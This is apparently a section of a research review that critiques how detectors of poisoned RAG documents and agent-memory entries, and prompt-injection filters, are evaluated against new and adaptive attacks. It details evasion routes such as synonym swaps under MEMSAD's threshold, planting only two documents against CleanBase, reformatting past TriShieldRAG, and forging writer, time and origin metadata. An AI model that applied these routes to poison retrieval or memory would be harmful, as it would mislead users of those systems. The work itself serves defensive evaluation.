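Researchers usually test a trained detector with a random split of poisoned and clean examples, training on one part and testing on the rest. This measures how well the detector handles fresh examples of the same attacks. It is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a new attack, because the texts of one attack tend to come from a few templates, or from one prompt to a language model.

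Suppose researchers have 300 poisoned texts, 100 from each of three attacks, and each attack uses five templates with 20 texts per template. If 70% of the texts are used for training, about 14 texts from each template will be in the training set and six in the test set. Almost every test text will have near-copies in the training data, so a classifier that has only memorised the 15 templates will score close to 100%.

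Leave-one-attack-out testing removes this shortcut. Researchers train on attacks A and B and test on C, then repeat with A and B each held out in turn. They must also choose the features and the threshold without looking at the held-out attack. Suppose detection is 98% with a random split but 90%, 85% and 30% when each attack is held out. The 30% is the most worrying result, and reporting only the 68% average would hide it. This test still covers only attacks that researchers already have, and it is too easy if the three attacks are variants of one method.

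Ren and colleagues report no test of D-SCAN, the detector that measures attention, on an attack, a language model or a dataset left out of training. They trained and tested it only on PoisonedRAG texts, using the standard training and test questions of three datasets, so the test used new questions but the same attack. The "multiple attack benchmarks" in their abstract are three sets of questions under this one attack, with clean passages from the same 2018 copy of English Wikipedia.

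The main tests of RevPRAG, which classifies activations, are broader and include two attacks besides PoisonedRAG. GARAG makes small changes to documents, and PRCAP adjusts documents word by word so that they match many queries. On HotpotQA with three language models, detection rates were 96.1% to 98.6% across all three attacks, with false alarm rates of 1.2% to 6.1%. Results were similar with four retrievers and on 3,000 open-ended questions, such as how to make a relationship last.

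However, *RevPRAG* does not say that any of these main tests used an attack, model or dataset held out of training. The similar rates could mean that all three attacks leave the same trace in the model, or that the classifier learns each attack separately. Training the classifier on two attacks and testing it on the third would distinguish these explanations, since a shared trace should let it detect the third. The researchers already had the texts needed for this test.

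The paper proposes building new training sets for emerging attacks. This would help only after someone has identified an attack and collected examples of it, so it would not protect the first victims.

Ren and colleagues ran the closest thing to an outside test of RevPRAG, and its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75. ReDeEP, a detector designed for a model's own factual errors, did better on all three datasets, with 0.77 to 0.84. But the test also included failed attacks, and Ren and colleagues do not explain how they trained RevPRAG for it, so the drop cannot be attributed to poor transfer alone.

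### Prompt-injection filters on memory poisoning

Testing prompt-injection filters on poisoned memories is a natural version of the missing-attack test. Developers built these filters to find text that gives a model unauthorised instructions, usually to be carried out immediately, but a poisoned memory may contain no instructions.

Torres and colleagues ran their GhostWriter messages through two such filters. DataFilter, a Llama model trained for the task, detected none of them. PromptArmor, which asks a general language model (here GPT-5.4-mini) to look for injections, detected 85% of the commanding messages and 6% of the politely worded ones. The model tended to classify messages with authoritative language as injections. The researchers give no false alarm rates, and the messages covered only 16 scenarios, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between the two styles.

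The researchers also sent the memory agents an ordinary prompt injection from AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. The agents saved it about as often as they saved the GhostWriter messages, but it affected later requests at most 16.7% of the time, largely because the agents seldom retrieved it. The texts these filters were designed to catch are therefore not representative of the most effective memory attacks.

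MPBench is a more complete test because it includes benign cases. Dash and colleagues tested four filters as released, then retrained or adapted three of them on memory-poisoning data. They divide the attacks into strong-signal attacks, which contain commands or conspicuous repetition, and weak-signal attacks, which look like ordinary facts, task records or procedures.

| Filter | All attacks detected | Strong signal | Weak signal | False alarm rate |
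|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

DataFilter did worse than guessing, flagging 23% of attacks and 53% of benign text. CommandSans did only slightly better than guessing before retraining. PromptArmor, which used a model with 70 billion parameters, did best by a wide margin but missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

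PromptArmor's rate for overt commands was almost the same in the two studies (85% and 84%), but its rate for quieter attacks was 6% in one and 42.5% in the other. The studies used different language models inside the filter and different texts, and either difference could explain the gap.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining did not meaningfully improve detection, and that the weakness is therefore structural. PromptArmor's results fit this conclusion, but those of the other two filters fit it less well. Retraining raised PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks from 18% to 47%, but it also increased false alarms and slightly worsened detection of strong signals. It improved CommandSans on every measure and cut false alarms by four-fifths. The original training data must therefore account for a good part of these filters' failures. But all three filters still missed more than half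 of the weak-signal attacks, which can read exactly like genuine entries.

The retrained filters may also have lower rates on a new attack. If the retraining data included the same six classes of templated attack as the test, the filters were tested on attacks similar to those they were trained on, as in a random split. Retraining on five classes and testing on the sixth would better estimate how the filters perform on a new attack.

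The sample also looks smaller than the full benchmark. Nearly all the overall rates correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 300, which suggests that the researchers tested about 300 attacks and 300 benign cases. With about 300 attacks, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points, so PromptArmor's apparent decline after adaptation, from 67.7% to 61.6%, could be due to chance.

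### MEMSAD's bound for new attacks

MEMSAD sets its threshold on clean entries alone, so in one sense every attack is new to it. Gowda proves a limit on how far its detection rate can change from a known attack to a new one:

|d_new − d_known| ≤ √(2gε) + (calibration error)

Here d is the detection rate at the same threshold, and the calibration error shrinks as the number of clean entries grows. The quantity g is an upper limit on the probability density of both attacks' scores, so neither attack can have a large group of entries with nearly identical scores. The quantity ε is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions, which is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

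If the scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, then g is about 0.40/σ and the main term becomes √(0.80ε/σ). At a distance of ε = 0.01σ, the detection rate can change by about 9 percentage points.

The bound loosens quickly, as MINJA and InjecMEM show. Gowda estimates that their average scores are 1.93σ and 1.27σ above the clean mean, a gap of 0.66σ. Under the normal model, the bound therefore allows their detection rates to differ by up to √(0.80 × 0.66), or about 73 percentage points. A defender who knew only MEMSAD's 40% detection rate for MINJA could have concluded nothing about its rate for InjecMEM, since the bound permits anything from 0% to 100%.

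If the detection rate starts at 40%, the bound permits zero detection at a distance of only 0.2σ. With the illustrative σ of 0.08, that distance is an average change in similarity of 0.016.

The bound also assumes that the defender knows ε. Gowda suggests estimating it from a validation set, but this requires examples of the new attack, and a defender with enough examples could measure the detection rate directly. The alternative is to derive ε from the encoder's smoothness, which requires a limit on how far the new attack's texts differ from the old ones. Either way, the theorem covers attacks whose scores resemble those of known attacks, and it does not guarantee that the next attack's scores will resemble them.

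### Attacks written to read naturally

Some newer attacks use text designed not to look planted, so they are a useful test of detectors developed on cruder material. In a study of 600 documents, people flagged 14.7% of those from one such attack, SilentRetrieval, compared with 56.7% of those from PoisonedRAG and 83.3% of those from an older attack.

The figures measure human suspicion, which may be only weakly related to a particular risk score. A SilentRetrieval document must still be retrieved, so a detector based on similarity to queries could catch it even if a reader would not. A low flag rate alone also doesn't prove that readers can't tell poisoned documents from clean ones, because they could still do so to some extent if they flagged clean documents much less often than 14.7%.

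Still, the large difference between the attacks is a reason for caution about tests that rely on PoisonedRAG. FilterRAG looks for short passages packed with words from the question and the answer, and TriShieldRAG's standard result depended on a copied question. An attack that spreads its content through a longer, more natural passage could avoid both signs, even if it wasn't designed to evade either detector.

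### A different language model or encoder

When an LLM judge produces the score, changing the model can change the result completely, as AM-Sentry's failure on Llama 3.1 8B showed. Ren and colleagues found a wide spread when they asked four models, without any training, to identify poisoned batches:

| Judge model | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.63 | 0.73 |
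| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The range covers the three question datasets. Someone who validated a judge with Qwen2.5-7B and then switched to the newer, larger Qwen3-30B would have gone from a useful detector to one close to chance.

Reporting only F1 would have hidden the problem, because Llama's F1 of about 0.68 on every dataset looks respectable. Half of the batches in this test were poisoned, so a detector that flags every batch would have a precision of 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

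Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models do worse because training them to follow instructions makes them trust retrieved text more. Four models from two families are too few to establish this, and one of the two smallest did worst. It is safer to assume that error rates measured with one model as the judge don't apply to another.

Detectors that read a model's internal values may not work on a different model. The activations of one model have no fixed correspondence to those of another, so a developer who changes the model has to collect new examples and retrain RevPRAG's classifier. RevPRAG's good results on five models show that its training procedure works on each of them, but not that a trained classifier transfers between them. A D-SCAN classifier is more likely to transfer because it uses the entropy and variance of attention, which are defined the same way in every model. But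 typical values may differ between models, and nobody has reported testing a D-SCAN classifier on a second model.

For scores based on embeddings, such as CleanBase's, the encoder matters more than the language model. Gowda tested MEMSAD with six encoders:

| Encoder | MINJA detected | InjecMEM detected | InjecMEM AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 80% | 40% | 0.816 | 0% |
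| MPNet-Base | 100% | 40% | 0.886 | 0% |
| Para-MiniLM | 100% | 0% | 0.645 | 0% |
| E5-Base | 100% | 100% | 0.946 | 0% |
| Contriever | 100% | 40% | 0.759 | 0% |
| BGE-Large | 100% | 80% | 0.928 | 8.6% to 13.8% |

MINJA detection transferred well across encoders, with an AUROC of at least 0.914 on each. Detection of InjecMEM entries ranged from none to all, depending on the encoder. Each attack had only five poisoned entries, so detecting two of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. The AUROC values varied less, but still widely, from 0.645 to 0.946.

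MEMSAD also caught every AgentPoison entry on all six encoders, but Gowda had calibrated it with the attacker's trigger, which a defender would rarely know.

The strictness setting, κ, may also need to change. With BGE-Large, between 9% and 14% of clean entries exceeded the threshold at κ = 2. Raising κ to 2.5 removed these false alarms but lowered InjecMEM detection from 80% to 60%. A developer could discover the false alarms without any poisoned entries, by scoring clean entries that were not used for calibration.

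These tests measure how well the detector transfers, but they do not show whether the system would have retrieved the InjecMEM entries that MEMSAD missed with Para-MiniLM.

Attacks can also transfer between encoders. In GhostWriter, the attacker rewrites a message until its embedding is close to those of emails on the target topic. Torres and colleagues gave the attacker one encoder (bge-small-en-v1.5) and the agents another (all-MiniLM-L6-v2). Agents running on GPT-5.4-mini or DeepSeek still retrieved about 94% of the attacks on average, so keeping the choice of encoder secret would have offered little protection here.

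### A different body of text

Distinguishing the attack from the detector matters even more when the text changes. Gowda ran all three attacks on the store of 82 factual passages and synthetic filler, targeting 50 questions from Natural Questions.

| Attack | Retrieved, synthetic store | Retrieved, Natural Questions store | MEMSAD detection, Natural Questions store |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, with trigger | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
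| MINJA | 14% | 58% | Not reported |
| InjecMEM | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third columns concern the attacks. AgentPoison transferred fully, MINJA became four times as successful, and InjecMEM stopped working. Gowda explains that InjecMEM failed because its templates were about security and did not match factual questions.

Only the last column concerns the detector, and its one figure is a detection rate of 0%. Gowda describes this as consistent with the failure of the attack, since the system retrieved none of the poison, and that is reasonable for these 50 questions. But MEMSAD decides whether to save an entry, so the undetected entries would remain in memory, where a later question about security might retrieve them.

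The missing MINJA figure is the more serious gap because MINJA became much more dangerous on the new text. Gowda says only that the threshold must be calibrated on queries in the same subject area as the victim's. With unrelated calibration queries, MEMSAD flagged almost every clean entry, and its AUROC for AgentPoison fell from 1.000 to 0.822. A threshold from the synthetic store should therefore not be reused on new material.

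Changing the memory system can have a similar effect. Mem0's rewriting, which stopped AgentPoison, also cut MINJA's retrieval rate from 14% to zero, but it cut InjecMEM's only from 7% to 5%. Rewriting can also remove or add features that a risk score depends on, so a developer would need to test the detector on the entries as Mem0 saves them. Gowda's Mem0 results include no detection rates for MEMSAD.

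## Attackers who know how entries are scored

A new attack can get past a detector by luck. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows something about the detector and changes the entries to avoid detection.

### What makes a test adaptive

Mohanty and colleagues take their standard from older research on machine-learning security, where the attacker must know the defence, target its specific mechanism and be free to change strategy. They report that when researchers applied this standard to earlier defences, ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs all failed, seven of nine defences from one conference relied on a flaw that only looked like robustness, and thirteen later defences also failed.

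A test of a risk score should state what the attacker knows, such as the general method, the exact threshold or the encoder, and what the attacker may change, such as the wording, the number of entries or the records of their origin. It should also require that the altered entry still be retrieved and still change the model's behaviour. Otherwise the test is meaningless, because an attacker could avoid any detector by planting a harmless note.

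Gowda describes the contest as a game in which the defender chooses a threshold first and the attacker then chooses the best entries to plant against it. The fairest way to measure a defence is therefore to compare the attacker's best results with and without it. A detector that the attacker can evade still helps if the evading entries are retrieved less often or have less effect. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time until a detector stops it completely, and the attacker then finds a version that always passes but succeeds only 50% of the time. The detector catches none of the altered entries, yet it has reduced the attacker's success rate from 80% to 50%. If the altered version also succeeded 80% of the time, the detector would be worthless against this attacker.

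### Synonyms against MEMSAD

MEMSAD rejects entries that are unusually similar to past queries. In Gowda's adaptive test, the attacker knows the threshold and replaces words with synonyms to lower the score, keeping only changes that leave the entry among the top k. The second column below comes from the main test, where the entries were unaltered:

| Attack | Passed unaltered | Passed with synonyms | Words replaced per entry | Change in similarity |
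|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 100% | 4.2 | −0.01 |
| MINJA | 60% | 80% | 3.8 | −0.02 |
| InjecMEM | 80% | 100% | 5.1 | −0.01 |

Retrieval success did not fall for any of the attacks, partly because the attacker discards any change that would push the entry out of the results. It also could not have fallen much for MINJA and InjecMEM, because the system rarely retrieved their entries even before the changes.

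The result seems to contradict the gradient coupling theorem, under which a small continuous change to an entry's embedding cannot lower its detection score without also lowering its similarity to the query. Gowda explains the result with a bound. Let r be the number of words replaced, and let ε be the farthest that one replacement can move the embedding. If R is the entry's similarity to the query and s is its detection score, then

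|change in R| ≤ rε

|change in s| ≤ rε

With ε = 0.004 and 5.1 replacements, neither can change by more than about 0.02. Gowda's explanation is that the theorem covers continuous movements, but replacing a word makes the embedding jump.

The jump is not essential, however. Even when the score and the similarity fall together, a small loss can take a poisoned entry below the threshold without changing its rank. Suppose the threshold is 0.46, a poisoned entry scores 0.47, and the closest clean entry has a similarity of 0.40 to the query. The poisoned entry loses similarity, as the theorem requires, but a fall of 0.02 takes it to 0.45, which is below the threshold and still high enough for it to be retrieved first.

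The bound also limits how far synonyms can lower a score. An entry that scores 0.49 could fall only to 0.47, and the detector would still reject it. Gowda's calibration formula implies that clean scores have a standard deviation of about 0.043, so a fall of 0.02 is just under half a standard deviation. Under the normal model used earlier for MINJA, that would lower detection from about 47% to 30%. This drop of about 17 points is close to the 20-point change in the table, but much smaller than the paper's main claim of 80% to 100% evasion suggests.

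That claim counts every altered entry that passed, including those that would have passed anyway. In the main test, MEMSAD caught no AgentPoison entries unless its calibration included the trigger, so synonyms could not lower detection further. A separate comparison in the paper also suggests a smaller effect. MEMSAD's detection rate fell from 100% to 80% for MINJA and from 20% to zero for InjecMEM. With the trigger in the calibration, it still caught every altered AgentPoison entry.

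The paper's results also conflict. MEMSAD missed 80% of the altered MINJA entries in one test and caught 80% in the other. A plot of 60 entries per condition shows it catching every unaltered entry, which would mean the synonyms caused nearly all the evasion. Different sets of entries and calibration queries may explain some of the conflict, but the size of the synonym effect is uncertain.

The effect on the agent is also uncertain, because Gowda remeasured only retrieval and assumed that the altered entries would influence the model as much as before. GPT-4o-mini never acted on the MINJA or InjecMEM entries, so altering them could not have reduced their influence. AgentPoison would be a better test, because in its original form it made an agent with email, calendar and other tools take a harmful action on 48% of 50 queries.

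Gowda also proves that, for one class of encoders, finding an evasion within a limited number of word changes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers little protection in practice, because attackers need to solve only their own case, and a simple search found evasions by replacing about four or five words.

### What character features recover

Synonyms have similar embeddings but different spellings, so Gowda built MEMSAD+, which adds a second score. This score measures how much the frequencies of short character sequences in an entry differ from those in clean entries. MEMSAD+ rejects an entry if either score is too high.

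The new score improved detection only for InjecMEM, from zero to 40% for altered entries and from 20% to 60% for the originals. Detection of altered MINJA entries stayed at 80%. If each attack was tested with five entries, as in some of the paper's other tests, the gain for altered InjecMEM entries is two entries.

A second reason to reject entries can only add flags, on clean entries as well as poisoned ones. The comparison does not include a false alarm rate, so some of the gain may come from a stricter rule. Gowda also does not describe an attack designed to avoid both scores.

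The mathematical result for MEMSAD+ gives less assurance than it seems to. It shows that r replacements can lower the character score by at most r times the largest change that one replacement can make. Gowda notes that this change is typically much larger than the change in the embedding. The character score is therefore sensitive to synonyms, but they don't necessarily raise it. An attacker could look for replacements that make the letters more typical, and the bound would allow the score to fall a long way.

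### Fewer or less similar documents against CleanBase

CleanBase flags groups of documents that are all close to each other. Jin and colleagues tested it against two attackers who make their planted documents less alike. The first knows the method but not its settings, and has a language model paraphrase the documents. The second knows everything, including the encoder, and optimizes the documents to stay close to the question but far from each other.

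These are averages over six datasets. The figures for the original attacks with CleanBase come from the main test, which was a separate set of runs:

| | Knows the method | Knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Documents missed, original attack | 5.7% | 34.2% |
| Documents missed, altered attack | 20.3% | 96.1% |
| Success with no defence, original | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Success with no defence, altered | 46.8% | 38.7% |
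| Success with CleanBase, original | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Success with CleanBase, altered | 20.0% | 37.3% |

CleanBase removes almost nothing against the attacker who knows everything. This attacker's adapted documents succeed 37.3% of the time with CleanBase and 38.7% without it, while the original documents would succeed 48.8% of the time without it. Jin and colleagues measure against the original documents without CleanBase, and report reductions of 32.7 percentage points for the first attacker and 11.5 for the second. They are right to count the success the attacker loses by adapting, but they overstate the second result when they call it robust.

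With no defence in place, the share of retrieved documents that were malicious fell from 95% to 73% for the fully informed attacker. For the paraphrasing attacker, it fell by only about one point, so that attacker's lower success came mostly from a weaker effect on the model.

There are some exceptions to the averages. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, both altered attacks succeeded slightly more often than the originals, even with no defence. On HotpotQA, the fully informed attacker succeeded 77% of the time with or without CleanBase.

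Geometry does not force the attacker to give up much. If m documents all have cosine similarity c to the question, and all pairs are equally similar, the lowest similarity each pair can have is

c² − (1 − c²) / (m − 1)

For five documents and the earlier illustrative threshold of 0.80, this value stays below the threshold until c reaches about 0.92. Five documents can therefore all be very close to the question without forming a group that CleanBase would detect. The penalty for attackers in the experiment reflects how hard it is to write such documents, and a better optimizer might reduce it.

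A simpler way to evade CleanBase is to plant only two documents, since it never flags a pair on its own. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the black-box PoisonedRAG attack without a defence succeeded 42% of the time with five documents and 29% with two, and CleanBase did not lower the 29% further. With CleanBase in place, an attacker who paraphrased five documents succeeded only 19% of the time, so planting two would work better. If attackers choose the better method, CleanBase lowers their success on FiQA by 13 points from 42%, instead of 23.

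The fully informed attacker also benefited because CleanBase and the retriever used the same encoder. A defender could use a different encoder for CleanBase and keep it secret, but CleanBase missed far more PoisonedRAG documents with the two alternatives that Jin and colleagues tried on Natural Questions. They acknowledge that CleanBase has no provable security guarantee and that stronger adaptive attacks may exist.

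### A formatting change against TriShieldRAG

Mohanty and colleagues tested a much less capable attacker, who knows which feature triggers TriShieldRAG's first layer and changes only the formatting of the documents, leaving their false claims intact. This attacker needs no access to the retriever and no optimization.

All 500 altered documents passed the first layer, and their scores fell from 0.500 to 0.000. The share of target questions that received the attacker's answer was:

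| | Original, no defence | Altered, no defence | Altered, all three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 89% | 86% | 85% |

With this change, the attacker lost 23 percentage points on Natural Questions but only three on HotpotQA. The original documents contain the target question, which helps the system retrieve them. Leaving it out may matter less on HotpotQA because the rest of the text is close enough to the question.

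On Natural Questions, the altered attack did slightly better with the defence than without it. The other two layers were meant to catch whatever passed the first, so their failure matters more than losing one filter.

### Why the later layers failed together

The second layer gives each retrieved document a trust score, with every component on a scale from 0 to 1:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

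The system drops documents that score below 0.35. Consistency measures how many words a document shares with the others in the batch. In the third layer, three language models from different companies answer the question using the remaining documents. The system accepts an answer if at least two models agree on it. If no two agree, the system removes the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and takes a second vote.

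Both layers assume that most of the retrieved documents are clean. In measurements, the consistency score started favouring poisoned documents when they made up 21.4% of the batch on Natural Questions, 25.1% on HotpotQA and 55.8% on MS MARCO. Mohanty and colleagues had first expected this to happen at 50%. Poisoned documents repeat the same claim in similar words, so they can become the most consistent group while still a minority. The threshold is higher on MS MARCO because its clean passages are short web snippets that share a lot of standard wording.

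Two poisoned documents out of five retrieved make up 40% of the batch, which is past the tipping point on the first two datasets. Attack success was 13% with one poisoned document and 42% with two. When every document was poisoned, the three models' average agreement was 0.96, and their answer was wrong 99% of the time. Using different models did not make their errors independent, because all three read the same documents. The second vote could not help, since it happens only when the models disagree.

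These results are probably too favourable to the defence. The software labelled every planted document as poisoned, which gave it a provenance value of 0.1, while ordinary documents of unknown origin had 0.5. This gave the clean documents an advantage of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. Mohanty and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, because a system that could label poisoned documents correctly would not need the defence.

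Labeling a poisoned document correctly did not always block it. A poisoned document with a consistency of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.6 would score 0.045 + 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.375 and still pass. With an ordinary label, it would score 0.555.

### Changing the records instead of the text

The attackers above had to change the documents. MemShield's metadata check looks for entries that share a writer, a time and a context tag. Similarity search uses none of these, so an attacker can change all three without making the text any harder to retrieve.

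Deshmukh and colleagues tested attackers who defeat some or all of these features. The detection rate fell from 0.99 in their main tests to 0.73 and 0.87 when the attacker defeated a single feature, and to 0.47 when the attacker defeated all of them.

The score's formula shows why one change is often not enough to evade detection. The sandwich attack described earlier had z ≈ 2.3, and MemShield flags anything above about 1.3. With the weights for Llama 3.1 8B, and assuming the features are not rescaled, spreading the entries out in time would lower z by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, to 1.7, and MemShield would still flag the batch. If the attacker also used four writers and four tags, z would fall to about 0.55 and the batch would pass.

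If no pattern remains in the metadata, this check should flag a poisoned batch about as often as a clean one. Most of the remaining detection rate of 0.47 may therefore come from the LLM judge, if it was running in this test. The judge alone averaged 0.38 in the main tests.

Deshmukh and colleagues reply that full evasion removes the coordination that MemShield targets. The records would no longer show coordination, but three planted notes with the same false answer still support each other in the model's context, whether they came from one account or three. To evade detection, the attacker needs multiple accounts and has to wait. This could be hard in a company where every account belongs to a known employee, and almost effortless on a public service with free registration.

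Forging an entry's origin helps the attacker in a similar way. Forgery restored only part of the attacker's success against CURATOR, the system in *Forget to Improve*. This fits CURATOR's design, in which the recorded origin is one of three features in the provenance risk.

Forging an entry's origin doesn't change its text, so the entry should be as easy to retrieve and as persuasive as before. But the attacker needs a way to falsify the record, and someone who can only email the agent may not have one. The defender can make this harder by having the storage software record the origin in a field that neither the agent nor outsiders can edit.

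### What avoiding the score costs

For CleanBase and TriShieldRAG, it is possible to compare the attacker's best result with and without the defence. The third column uses the altered attack, which did better against the defence than the original in every row:

| Defence and attacker | Best result, no defence | Best result, defence on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase, method known | 52.7% | 20.0% | 32.7 points |
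| CleanBase, everything known | 48.8% | 37.3% | 11.5 points |
| TriShieldRAG, Natural Questions | 79% | 62% | 17 points |
| TriShieldRAG, HotpotQA | 89% | 85% | 4 points |

The last column is an upper limit on each defence's protection, because a better attack could only reduce it. The FiQA result shows how easily this can happen.

CleanBase does best here because attackers benefit from having several similar documents. These fill more of the search results and repeat the false answer, so using fewer or less similar documents usually weakens the attack. The copied question in TriShieldRAG's test helps the attacker on one dataset but is nearly unnecessary on the other. The writer and time records in MemShield play no role in retrieval, so that defence depends on how hard they are to fake.

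An attacker can evade MEMSAD by reducing a poisoned entry's similarity to the query just enough to get below the threshold, which can leave the entry's rank unchanged. In theory, though, MEMSAD should be the hardest detector to evade, because it measures the property that retrieval depends on. Evading it without losing rank would be harder if clean entries on the same subject were nearly as close to the query, because a small loss of similarity would then push the poisoned entry down the ranking. A store with many notes on a subject may therefore be better protected than one with few notes using the same detector.

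AM-Sentry does not test an adaptive attacker. Its strictest policy admitted about 15% of GhostWriter messages with the three stronger models, but the attacker did not revise messages after a rejection. An attacker who knows the checklist can do at least as well, because they can always reuse the old messages.

An attacker who does not know the checklist could still keep submitting new versions of an entry. If each version had an independent 15% chance of admission, the chance that at least one was admitted would be 56% after five attempts and 80% after ten. Versions of the same message are not independent, so the real figures could be lower, but an attacker who learns from each rejection could also do better. A program can run this search much faster than a person. *Trojan Hippo* uses automated red-team tests, in which software acts as the attacker, to examine memory defences.
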